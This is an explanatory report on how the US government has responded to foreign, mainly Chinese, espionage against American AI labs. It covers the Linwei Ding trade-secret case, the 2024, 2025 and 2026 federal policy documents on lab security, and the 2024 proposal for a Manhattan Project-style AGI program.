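# US government positions on foreign espionage against American AI labs

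## What foreign spies want from AI labs, and the FBI's case against China

Since 2024 the US government has repeatedly said that foreign states, especially China, are trying to obtain American AI labs' technology. AI labs are companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, that develop the most capable AI models. Official texts usually call them "AI developers". The US government has responded with warnings, prosecutions, sanctions and promises of help from the intelligence agencies. China's government rejects the accusation and says the country's progress in AI comes from its own research.

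An AI lab holds several things worth taking. The most compact is a file of model weights, the numbers produced by training that make up a finished model. Anyone who has the file can run the model without paying to train it. Employees can also take algorithmic insights, or know-how about training and running models, in documents or in their memory, and these insights stay useful for future models. A rival could use a lab's chip and data center designs to learn how to make thousands of processors work as one machine. A model's outputs are also valuable because a company can train its own model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation.

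Hackers can copy files over a network. An employee or contractor can pass secrets out, willingly or under pressure, which security officials call the insider threat. Investors may see technical material before investing, and research partners may get access to people and systems. President Biden's October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI lists much the same methods. Distillation requires only accounts that can send a model many questions, not a break-in. In April 2026 the White House accused China of "industrial-scale campaigns" to take American models, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft* (2026).

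Six public bodies recur in the story:

- The FBI investigates spying inside the United States and leads on counterintelligence there, the work of detecting and stopping foreign intelligence services, including by warning their targets.
- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates the country's intelligence agencies.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks.
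- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps companies and public bodies defend their computer systems.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests AI models and works with the labs on standards.
- The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body, advises Congress and cannot bind it.

### What the FBI has said

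The FBI's best-known figure on China predates the current alarm about AI. In July 2020 Christopher Wray, then the bureau's director, said it was opening a China-related counterintelligence case "approximately every ten hours" (Axios, *FBI director says China aims to become "world's only superpower"*, 2020), which works out at nearly 900 a year. The figure counts cases opened, whether or not a theft was proved. Wray's speech also went well beyond companies' secrets, covering the hack of the credit bureau Equifax, stolen military technology and economic pressure on American state and local politicians. The figure does not show how many cases involved AI.

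Kash Patel, who became FBI director in February 2025, has continued to make the bureau's case against China. According to Fox News' *Kash Patel*, he said in 2026 that an alleged China-linked hacker named Xu had targeted research on treatments and vaccines during the COVID pandemic. Prosecutors also tie Xu to the "HAFNIUM" campaign against Microsoft's email servers, which reached more than 12,000 organizations in the United States. Fox News' account of the charge does not mention AI labs, but the indictment describes Chinese intelligence services hiring private contractors for their hacking, which hides the state's involvement. If they work this way, an intrusion at an AI lab could look like ordinary crime for a long time.

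AI became prominent in the FBI's case against China in October 2023, when Wray brought the intelligence chiefs of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand to Stanford University for a summit with technology companies. Together with the US, these countries form the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance. The five chiefs appeared together in public at a session hosted by the Hoover Institution (2023). They accused China of stealing intellectual property wholesale and named AI as a target, along with quantum computing, biotechnology and robotics, according to Computer Weekly's *Five Eyes chiefs warn of Chinese spying campaign*. Wray added that China had a larger hacking program than all other major nations combined. He listed the methods as "cyber intrusions, human intelligence operations, seemingly innocuous corporate investments and transactions", as quoted from Reuters in IP CloseUp's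 *FBI Chief Fears that A.I. will Embolden China to Steal Even More* (2023).

Wray said that month that the FBI had about 2,000 active investigations into Chinese theft of information. That figure counts open cases, while the 2020 figure was the rate at which new cases were opened, so comparing them cannot show whether the problem grew. Wray also did not say how many of the 2,000 cases involved AI. The chiefs claimed both that China steals AI and that it uses AI to hack and spy. Officials often treat these as one claim, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

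By March 2024 the FBI could cite the arrest of a Google engineer, Linwei Ding. In the Justice Department announcement, Wray commented on the lengths to which "affiliates of companies based in the People's Republic of China" would go to steal American innovation. He was careful to accuse only people connected to companies, and prosecutors had charged nothing more at that stage.

The FBI's tone hardened after a jury convicted Ding in January 2026. Sanjay Virmani, head of the bureau's San Francisco office, said that the theft of advanced AI "for the benefit of the People's Republic of China" threatened America's technological edge. Other FBI statements under Patel have been vaguer. A spokesperson told The Bulwark that the bureau was preparing for the effect of quantum technology and AI on counterintelligence threats, which could mean that spies target AI, use it, or both. In September 2026,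 the FBI co-signed an advisory on the copying of American models. Of all these statements, only those about Ding came with evidence that a court then tested.

### The Linwei Ding case

Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the software for its supercomputing data centers. In May 2022 he began copying information from internal documents into the notes application on his company laptop, turning the notes into PDF files, and uploading them to his personal cloud account. He continued for about a year. Prosecutors put the total at 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. The Justice Department's press release on the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, gives a smaller figure of more than two thousand pages containing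 AI trade secrets. The larger number probably covers everything Ding moved.

The files described Google's AI infrastructure, not an AI model. They covered the company's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units, its systems built on graphics processors, and a custom network card. They also covered the software that lets chips exchange data and the software that coordinates thousands of them as one supercomputer. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) notes that some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on the chipmaker Nvidia. A rival with these files would still have had to build or buy the hardware and train its own models.

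While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of an early-stage Chinese company. By early 2023 he was founding a company in China, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and telling potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's. Late that year he applied to a government "talent plan" in Shanghai, meant to attract skilled people to China, and wrote that he wanted to help bring the country's computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

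A grand jury first indicted Ding in March 2024 on four counts of theft of trade secrets. In February 2025, a new indictment raised these to seven and added seven counts of economic espionage, with one count of each crime for every category of secret, according to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National In Relation To Alleged Plan To Steal*. The two crimes overlap almost entirely but differ in the thief's state of mind about a foreign government.

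| | Theft of trade secrets | Economic espionage |
|---|---|---|
| What prosecutors must prove about a foreign state | Nothing | That the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agent |
| Maximum penalty for each count | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5 million |
| Jury, January 2026 | Guilty on all seven counts | Guilty on all seven counts |
| Judge, August 2026 | Verdict upheld | Acquittal |
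| Who is appealing | Ding | The Justice Department |

In April 2025, long before the trial, District Judge Vince Chhabria signaled that he would probably let the espionage charges go ahead, but said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case over a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. An earlier ruling had also narrowed the government's case, Courthouse News reported. On two of their theories, prosecutors had to show that Ding intended or knew of a benefit to the Chinese state, and "not solely China as a country" or himself, so a plan to strengthen Chinese industry would not be enough.

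The trial lasted 11 days. The jury took three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Ding's lawyers then asked Chhabria to set the verdict aside, and the argument centered on dates. Prosecutors had dated the theft to between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence that Ding meant to work with Chinese state bodies came from September 2023 and after. In June 2026, Chhabria told prosecutors that Ding's conduct in the autumn could hardly establish what he had intended in April, and called the inference a "real stretch", as Courthouse News reported.

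The prosecutors replied that a reasonable jury could trace the plan to work with the state back to May 2022. They also argued that the uploads and the December 2023 download were a single continuing crime, so the later intent covered both. Chhabria objected to this second argument because the prosecutors had never told the jury that the December download was itself a theft. The espionage counts were therefore in trouble partly because of how the government had argued its case. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, said the prosecutors could have fixed the problem with "a few sentences" at trial.

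In late June Chhabria denied Ding's request for an acquittal or a new trial but left the question of benefit to the Chinese government for later, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). He decided that question on August 20, acquitting Ding of economic espionage. In addition to timing, he cited a lack of evidence at trial that Ding's colleagues in China were connected with the government or that Ding meant to hand secrets to an official. By late 2023 Ding had only formed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

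The Justice Department is appealing. A judge can acquit after a guilty verdict only by finding that no reasonable jury could have convicted on the evidence, a standard that The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* describes as demanding. The government told the jury that Ding wanted to help two state-controlled entities with an AI supercomputer and custom chips. It can argue that a state body benefits from getting a working supercomputer, regardless of who profits from the sale. That argument seems respectable, but it doesn't close the gap between the theft and the evidence of intent, and an appeals court would also have to accept the prosecutors' account of the dates.

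The theft convictions stand for now, although Ding, too, is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). His sentence was light compared with the maximum. On September 1, 2026, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*).

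The State Department then imposed sanctions, which don't require a jury verdict. On October 19 it sanctioned Zhisuan, the startup program MiraclePlus, which had given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake, and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. It said Zhisuan had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from, significant theft of trade secrets". That ground doesn't require a Chinese official to have been behind the theft, so the acquittal didn't prevent the sanctions. China's commerce ministry called the move "egregious" and said the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

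Other economic espionage cases have also gone badly for the government. In July 2026 the Justice Department permanently dropped a 15-year-old case against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company. The law firm Sidley observes in *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* that criminal court is often the hardest place to get a result against a foreign competitor, and points to civil suits and trade measures as alternatives. Some prosecutions do succeed, and Walter Liew got 15 years for economic espionage in 2014. But a prosecutor has to prove one person's intent beyond reasonable doubt in open court, while an intelligence analyst can rely on intercepts and informants that no jury will see. A failed espionage charge is therefore weak evidence that China's government is not after AI secrets, though the FBI also cannot use Ding's case as proof that it is. On the record as of December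 2026, Ding is an insider who stole chip and data-center designs to start a business.

A much more serious allegation has not led to charges. News reports in November 2026, citing anonymous sources, said US intelligence believes Chinese intelligence recruited an associate of Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia. Beijing denies the story. Nvidia supplies chips to the AI labs but is not one of the companies whose models the government says it wants to protect. Even if true, the reports would therefore show interest in the supply chain, not a breach at a lab.

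### Suspicion and capacity

The House Select Committee on China heard testimony on economic espionage on June 25, 2026, two months before the Ding acquittal. David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told members that China had driven its economic and military rise through a campaign of theft that combined hacking, human spies, academic collaboration and commercial investment. His written *Statement for the Record* (Shedd, 2026) ranks Chinese industrial espionage among the greatest threats to the free world. It also names AI, advanced telecommunications, quantum computing and hypersonic weapons as four technologies that could determine the global order.

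Other witnesses accepted that Beijing goes after foreign secrets but objected to broad measures against students, property owners and researchers of Chinese descent, or against private Chinese companies, which they feared would make the United States less secure. John Yang, head of the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, asked for "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer", as reported by Magnier (2026) in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*. In 2022 the Justice Department had ended its China Initiative, a four-year prosecution program, after complaints that it treated scientists as suspects because of their Chinese ties.

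Yang's point matters in practice for AI labs, which employ many researchers born in China. If suspicion is based on ancestry, a lab may lose people it needs, and its staff may become less willing to tell the FBI when a foreign intelligence service approaches them. Ding's bulk uploads to a private account and his undisclosed role at another company were better warning signs than his nationality, and an employer can look for such conduct in anyone.

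That kind of targeted work takes experienced investigators, and the FBI may be short of them. In October 2026, NPR's Ryan Lucas reported deep cuts to the FBI's counterintelligence squads, which he attributed to President Trump and Patel's decision to focus on violent crime and immigration (Lucas, 2026, *FBI's spy hunting squads hit with deep cuts*). He reported that many squads had only 50 to 60 percent of their posts filled, and in a follow-up that squads in some offices had shrunk by as much as half (Lucas, 2026, *FBI counterintelligence squads are now severely understaffed, as threats only grow*). The FBI denied the account. These figures are for counterintelligence squads in general, so they don't show how many agents work with the AI labs, most of which are in the San Francisco office's territory.

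Robert Anderson, who led FBI counterintelligence from 2012 to 2014, told The Bulwark that the changes under Patel were "a disaster". The FBI responded that it was working with agencies across the government, publicizing adversaries' tactics and seeking policy changes that would let it protect the country better. Its response did not address how many people were left to do this work.

Recent executive orders gave the FBI and the intelligence agencies specific duties to protect quantum research from foreign spies. For AI, Defense One reported in July 2026 that the White House had told security agencies to help safeguard American technology but had set up no dedicated counterintelligence framework. State governments are poorly placed to fill that gap. Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, told Defense One (2026) that many of them are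 not well equipped to track Chinese spying or respond to it.

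## Counterintelligence help for AI labs in the 2024 memorandum and the 2025 Action Plan

The federal government came closest to such a framework on October 24, 2024, when President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on AI*. Most of the memorandum concerns the government's own use of AI, but section 3.2 covers protecting American AI from foreign intelligence services. It begins with the judgment that foreign states "almost certainly" aim to obtain the results of American AI work and use them for their own security. Biden made it US policy to protect the AI work of companies, universities and nonprofits from such threats and, as necessary, to give these organizations "appropriate Government assistance".

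### What section 3.2 ordered

Biden gave the National Security Council staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence 90 days to review the President's Intelligence Priorities and the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, the two documents that rank what the intelligence agencies should find out. The reviewers had to recommend changes that would help the agencies spot foreign intelligence threats to American AI and to closely related industries, such as chip design and production.

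A lab would benefit only after several steps. An agency would first have to learn, for example, that a foreign service planned to recruit one of the lab's engineers. Someone would then have to remove any details that might expose the source, and the FBI or another agency would have to warn the lab. The 90-day review covers only the start of this process.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence also had 180 days to identify "critical nodes in the AI supply chain" and list the most plausible ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise them, with required help from the departments of Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security. The agencies then had to "take all steps, as appropriate and consistent with applicable law" to reduce the risks. This is the firmest language in section 3.2, and it covers sabotage as well as theft. But the agencies could choose the steps,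 and the memorandum did not tell them to show the list to the companies on it.

The 2024 memorandum also instructed the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a Treasury-led group of agencies that reviews foreign investments for security risks, to consider, "as appropriate", whether a deal would give a foreign actor access to secrets about training methods, algorithmic improvements or hardware. This instruction had no deadline because it applied to every deal the committee reviews. However, the committee can do little about an investor who reads a lab's technical documents during negotiations and then drops the deal.

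The committee also had to look out for "critical technical artifacts", the memorandum's new term for information, usually specific to one model or a group of related models, that "would substantially lower the costs of recreating, attaining, or using the model's capabilities" if someone else obtained it. Model weights qualify, and training data and code sometimes do. The definition depends on how much work a thief would save, so it can still apply if the technology changes. General know-how about training fits the definition less well because it isn't tied to a particular model, which may be why the instruction to the committee lists training methods separately.

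### The fact sheet and the memorandum

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) described the memorandum in stronger terms than its text supports. It said the memorandum made collection on competitors' operations against American AI "a top-tier intelligence priority" and directed agencies to give developers "timely cybersecurity and counterintelligence information". On these points, Section 3.2 provides only for a review that might have led to a higher priority and a general policy of helping as necessary. Bloomberg Government's *White House Tasks US Intel Agencies With Hunting Down AI Theft* (2024) also attributed both orders to the memorandum.

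The rest of the unclassified text comes only a little closer to what the fact sheet promised. The Defense Department, CISA, the FBI and the NSA had to publish, where appropriate, guidance on known AI vulnerabilities and threats, and on how to deal with them while training and running models. Any lab can use this guidance, but it doesn't replace a private warning about a particular spy. Biden also made the AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, the developers' main point of contact, but for voluntary testing of what models can do.

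The stronger orders may be in the memorandum's classified annex. The public text reveals only that the annex covers additional sensitive issues, including "countering adversary use of AI", which is a different problem from theft. The fact sheet is therefore good evidence of what Biden's White House wanted, but weaker evidence that the agencies had orders to do it. *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government's Role in AI Development* (Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2024) reports that the American Civil Liberties Union complained about the secrecy at the time, saying that the national security agencies were being "left to police themselves". The group was worried about the agencies' own use of AI, but outsiders also struggle to check what help the labs got.

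The review of priorities was due on January 22, 2025, two days after Donald Trump replaced Biden as president, and the supply-chain list was due on April 22. Neither order called for a public report, so the lack of one wouldn't show that the agencies had missed the deadline. In May 2025, the NSA's AI Security Center, CISA, the FBI and allied agencies published advice on securing the data used to train and run AI systems. The memorandum had called for this kind of guidance, though the advice dealt more with tampering than with stolen models.

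### The Action Plan's security provisions

The Trump White House released its *2025 AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. The plan's passage on protecting AI companies makes a single recommendation, that the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and suitable intelligence agencies work with leading developers so that the companies can "actively protect AI innovations from security risks", including hackers and insider threats. The passage doesn't mention any foreign state, counterintelligence or the FBI. It could apply to criminal gangs as well as Chinese intelligence officers, and it leaves the main responsibility with the companies.

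The plan also calls for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center under the Department of Homeland Security. Banks and electricity companies have long had similar centers, where they pool reports of attacks so that others can protect themselves. The AI center would share information about threats to AI across "critical infrastructure sectors", so it would mainly serve organizations that use AI, such as hospitals and power companies. Labs could still learn from it about new ways of attacking AI systems, but it would have too many members to be a good place to share sensitive intelligence about a spy.

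The Action Plan also recommends new technical standards for high-security data centers, which must withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". A lab would need that level of protection to keep its model weights from a major intelligence service. But the plan proposes the standards for data centers where the military and intelligence agencies use AI, not for those where labs train their models. Labs' data centers could still come to meet the standards, because industry would help write them and some companies build data centers for both the government and the labs.

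CAISI would work with the labs on security, support the information-sharing center and help write the data center standards. It would advise and test, but the plan gives it no power to inspect labs or order them to fix weaknesses.

### Publishing weights while protecting them

The Action Plan also encourages companies to release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Startups can adapt such models without depending on a single supplier, and organizations with sensitive data can run them on their own computers. The White House also saw a strategic benefit, since American open models could become the standard in business and research worldwide. The policy still had industry support as of December 2026. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance was urging Congress to preserve that access,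 citing lower costs among other benefits.

Publishing a model's weights seems to clash with protecting secrets, since a foreign intelligence service can then get them for free. But the Action Plan treats the decision to release a model as "fundamentally up to the developer". A company that publishes can choose which model to release and when, and can keep its best model and its training methods secret, while theft takes that choice away.

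The answer works well for property rights but less well for national security. A model that would be dangerous in a foreign army's hands is just as dangerous when its developer gives it away. The two policies are compatible as long as companies publish models that are well behind their best or that add little to what rivals already have, but the plan doesn't require either.

### The 2026 replacement

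Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum on June 5, 2026, more than 16 months after Biden left office, and replaced it with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the old memorandum outdated and blames it for "ideological mandates" and for making the military dependent on single suppliers. None of these complaints concerns protecting labs from spies.

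The new memorandum is more specific than either earlier document about what help a lab could get. Trump gave the Defense Department (which his administration calls the Department of War), the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. The help may include intelligence about threats, joint exercises in which experts attack a system to find its weak points, and better protection for data centers. It may also include joint security research and the kind of technical support the government gives to defense suppliers.

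The government can also help with "personnel vetting", which addresses the insider threat. A lab can check a job candidate's references, but it can't search intelligence files for ties to a foreign intelligence service. Careless vetting could treat Chinese ancestry as a warning sign. The memorandum doesn't specify who would do the vetting or what a lab should do with an unfavorable result.

| | 2024 memorandum | 2025 Action Plan | 2026 memorandum |
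|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Foreign states using research ties, investments, insiders and hacking | Hackers, insiders and others | Threats to the most advanced AI, including "malicious distillation attacks" |
| In charge | Director of National Intelligence, with National Security Council staff on the review of priorities | Defense, Homeland Security, CAISI and intelligence agencies | Defense, Energy, Director of National Intelligence and NSA |
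| Deadlines | 90 and 180 days | None | 120 days |
| Help for labs | Assistance "as necessary" | Collaboration on security | Partnerships for willing companies |
| Security duties on labs | None | None | None |

The agencies in charge have changed with each policy document, which makes it harder for a lab to know whom to call. The FBI director received the 2026 memorandum, but the FBI isn't among the agencies that must develop the partnerships. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, isn't listed as a recipient. The NSA's role has grown the most. It has deep technical knowledge and sees foreign hackers at work abroad, but a lab that suspects one of its own employees would still need the FBI.

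The focus of intelligence collection has also shifted. In 2024, Biden wanted the agencies to get better at detecting foreign operations against American AI. The 2026 memorandum directs the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize information about foreign countries' AI. That information could show which American secrets a rival lacks, but collecting it is different from catching the people sent to steal them. The public text has no equivalent of Biden's review, though a new classified annex, due by early September 2026, may contain one.

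The 120 days ended on October 3, 2026. The memorandum doesn't require the agencies to publish a list of partners, so outsiders can't easily tell how many labs have accepted help. The NSA's deputy director likewise didn't say which companies were taking part in a related program for testing new models, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

The testing program stems from Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, and which was published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order's stated policy includes protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but its detailed instructions mostly cover the defense of government computers, a clearinghouse for software flaws, and the prosecution of people who use AI to break into computers. Under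 the voluntary testing program, a lab can give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order requires safeguards against hackers and insiders during that time. These safeguards matter because each new group with access to an unreleased model gives spies another target.

### Voluntary help or binding rules

None of these four documents obliges a lab to meet a security standard. Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closer by directing the Commerce Department to require companies developing the most powerful models to report who held the weights and how they protected them from intruders and hackers. A company with poor security could have complied by describing it accurately, but the government would have known about it. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, which removed the basis for the reports, and the Action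 Plan contains no similar requirement.

The government can also set security terms as a customer. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Defense Department to develop security requirements for the AI it buys, covering insider threats and theft among other risks. These requirements could apply to many of the leading companies. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight of them to put their AI on its classified networks, according to the White House. But a contract covers only what the government buys, and a lab's most valuable model may be one it hasn't yet offered to anyone.

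California went further than Washington by requiring the largest developers to publish and follow a safety plan that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights. The law, SB 53, was signed in September 2025. It set no minimum level of protection and left the companies to choose their own measures.

In Congress, several bills could change the federal position:

- The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2027 by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*.
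- A bipartisan Senate bill would have the Pentagon create reporting requirements for large AI contractors, along with voluntary guidance, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.
- The FRONTIER Act, a broad AI bill, was still waiting for a committee to take it up in August, when one congressman wanted to add rules on containing AI systems, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*.

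Critics of the voluntary approach argue that too much depends on each company's judgment. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, want the federal government to treat lab security as "a national security responsibility, not a private business decision". In March 2025, before the Action Plan came out, the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommended that the government work with industry to raise "security requirements" for AI labs and data centers. The plan calls for working with industry but does not include those requirements.

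The economic case for requirements is that a lab pays the full cost of its security, while the whole country bears much of the loss if a foreign state steals a model. A lab in a close race with its competitors may therefore spend less on security than would be best for the country. A single stolen model could also wipe out America's lead, at least for a while. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, cites estimates made after the Chinese company DeepSeek's success that China was only seven to ten months behind.

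The Trump administration defends voluntary help by arguing that American companies lead because the government has refused to burden them with rules. Executive Order 14409 states that its section on new models doesn't authorize mandatory licensing. That clause wouldn't rule out a security standard, which a company could meet without asking permission to release anything, but it shows that the White House is wary of binding rules. Detailed rules may also go out of date quickly in a field that changes every few months, and a lab that fears punishment may be slower to report a break-in.

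Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that the national security agencies rely on AI that they didn't build and can't replicate. They therefore try to influence the companies with lucrative contracts and offers of help. Nguyen accepts much of this approach but wants Congress to write the main parts of the 2026 memorandum into law. That would make them harder for a later president to drop than Biden's memorandum, which his successor could cancel with a signature.

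The case for voluntary help is strongest for intelligence sharing, staff vetting and joint exercises, which work badly with an unwilling partner. The case for voluntary reporting is much weaker. A short confidential report on how a lab protects its weights would cost little compared with training a model, and without one the government can't easily tell whether the companies that decline its help are the ones that need it most. The government would still need investigators to act on better reporting, and the FBI's counterintelligence squads are reportedly short of staff.

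## The 2024 proposal for a Manhattan Project to build AGI

On November 19, 2024, less than four weeks after Biden signed the 2024 memorandum, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission sent Congress an annual report with 32 recommendations. The *2024 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2024) recommends first that Congress create and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" that would race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The name refers to the secret American effort that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The Commission wanted the government to pay companies to build AI faster, while Biden and Trump both offered to help companies guard the AI they were already building.

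The Commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. An AI that equaled a good professional in every field would meet only the first part of this definition, so the program's managers would have had to decide what counted as finishing.

All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report. It covers events only up to October 11, 2024, so it does not discuss the memorandum.

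### Contracts and priority ratings

The Commission listed two specific actions. The first was for Congress to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", and matching funds, to hire leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Congress normally funds agencies one year at a time, which makes it hard for them to promise a company business far in advance. Under a multiyear contract, the government commits to buying for several years and usually owes the company a payment if it cancels. A company with such a commitment can borrow more easily to build a data center that will take years to pay for itself.

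The commissioners did not specify the program's size. Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* notes that they gave no specific funding plans. In an interview for Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea to the others, said the program would have to run through contracts with AI companies but that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch.

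The second action was a "DX" rating from the secretary of defense. Under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which lets the government have its orders filled first, a DX order goes ahead of both unrated orders and those with the lower "DO" rating. An American company that receives a rated order generally has to accept it and, if necessary, delay other customers' orders to deliver on time. It must also put the rating on its own orders for the parts it needs, so the priority passes down the supply chain. In 2007 the Pentagon used the DX rating to speed up production of mine-resistant vehicles for the war in Iraq.

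The Commission wanted the rating for "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem", which could include electrical transformers and cooling equipment as well as chips. If only one lab worked on the project, it could get its hardware before its competitors. If all the leading labs took part, their orders would have equal priority, and other buyers of the same equipment would face the delays. American law can't force foreign manufacturers to put rated orders first, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

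### A Manhattan Project without the secrecy

In the original Manhattan Project, the Army controlled the sites, investigated workers, censored mail and told most people only what they needed for their own jobs. The Commission's recommendation provides for funding and priority but includes none of these security measures. It does not require security clearances or protected sites, and it gives no role to the FBI or any other counterintelligence agency.

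The commissioners described the contracts and the rating as "among" the actions they wanted, which left room for security measures. Their fifth recommendation would explicitly require prior approval and continuing oversight of Chinese involvement in biotechnology companies operating in the United States, including in research. But they attached no such condition to the companies that would receive money for AGI.

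Kuiken told Axios that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon program were both "contracts with industry". Companies did much of the work on each, and the chemical company DuPont built and ran the wartime plutonium plant. But the Army imposed secrecy on its contractors, while NASA carried out much of Apollo in public, so contracts alone don't determine how well a project keeps its secrets.

A president could have written strict security terms into the AGI contracts, and labs that wanted the money would have had a strong reason to accept them. This would have given Washington more leverage than the voluntary partnerships of the 2026 memorandum. Without such terms, the program could have made spying easier. Rated orders would have passed through many suppliers, each of which would have learned something about what the project was buying. The program would also have concentrated valuable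 research in fewer places, and its prestige would have made those places easier for foreign intelligence services to identify.

### The case for a race

The Commission's argument starts from close competition between the United States and China. Its report describes the two countries as "neck and neck", with the lead varying by technology, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. That judgment covers a range of emerging technologies, so it doesn't establish that China was level with the United States in the pursuit of AGI.

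Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who was then also an adviser to Palantir's chief executive, cited history in support of the project, telling Reuters that countries that are first to exploit a period of rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. Digital Watch reports that he also pointed to China's rapid progress toward AGI and suggested simpler rules for building data centers. Palantir sells AI software to the government, so it had an interest in more federal spending on AI.

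The argument depends on how long a lead in AGI would last. A lead of a few months might grow into a lasting advantage if the first country to reach AGI could use it to improve its AI much faster than others. Being first would matter much less if rivals could soon copy the result or steal the weights. The missing security provisions are therefore a weakness in the case for racing, because a foreign state would gain more from theft if the lead were more valuable.

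Kuiken argued that Washington should assume China's progress could surprise it at any time, and shouldn't wait for intelligence agencies to report that the US had fallen behind. His defense relied less on evidence about China's present position. When he spoke to Axios in February 2025, DeepSeek's success had just strengthened his argument. Randall Schriver, then the Commission's vice chair, hoped DeepSeek's success would also help the new administration tighten export controls.

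### Objections to the project

The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024) that the Commission had offered thin evidence that China was racing to build AGI. A government can spend heavily on AI for factories, surveillance and weapons without trying to build a machine that surpasses people at everything. The introduction to the Commission's report is consistent with Lovely's argument, since it mentions AI only once, last in a list of industries that China subsidizes, after chips, aviation, batteries and robotics.

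A later Commission staff paper, *Two Loops* (March 2026), gives Lovely's objection more support. It links China's idea of "general AI" to practical goals such as manufacturing productivity, and describes a strategy built on open models, which factories, logistics networks and robot makers can adopt cheaply. Their use produces real-world data that American companies may struggle to match, even if their models score higher on tests. This strategy could make China very powerful in AI, but a crash program to reach AGI first would be an odd response to it.

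However, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has openly described AGI as the company's goal, and a government can back a successful company quickly. Kuiken's argument about surprise also doesn't depend on proof of a Chinese AGI program, because it presents the American project as insurance. But the Commission gave no estimate of the cost, which is needed to judge whether that insurance is worthwhile. Better intelligence on Chinese AI would be a cheaper first step, and Trump ordered the agencies to make it a priority in 2026.

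Even if Lovely is right about the race, China could still have good reasons to steal from American labs. Lohn (2026), a security researcher, told the Commission that China "appears to be competing in a different AI race" but may still want model weights, training know-how and chips. Theft could help Chinese industry and weaken American companies' markets and influence. A stolen model would be useful for running a factory even if the thief didn't want to build AGI, so the case for protecting labs doesn't depend on whether the US should race to build it.

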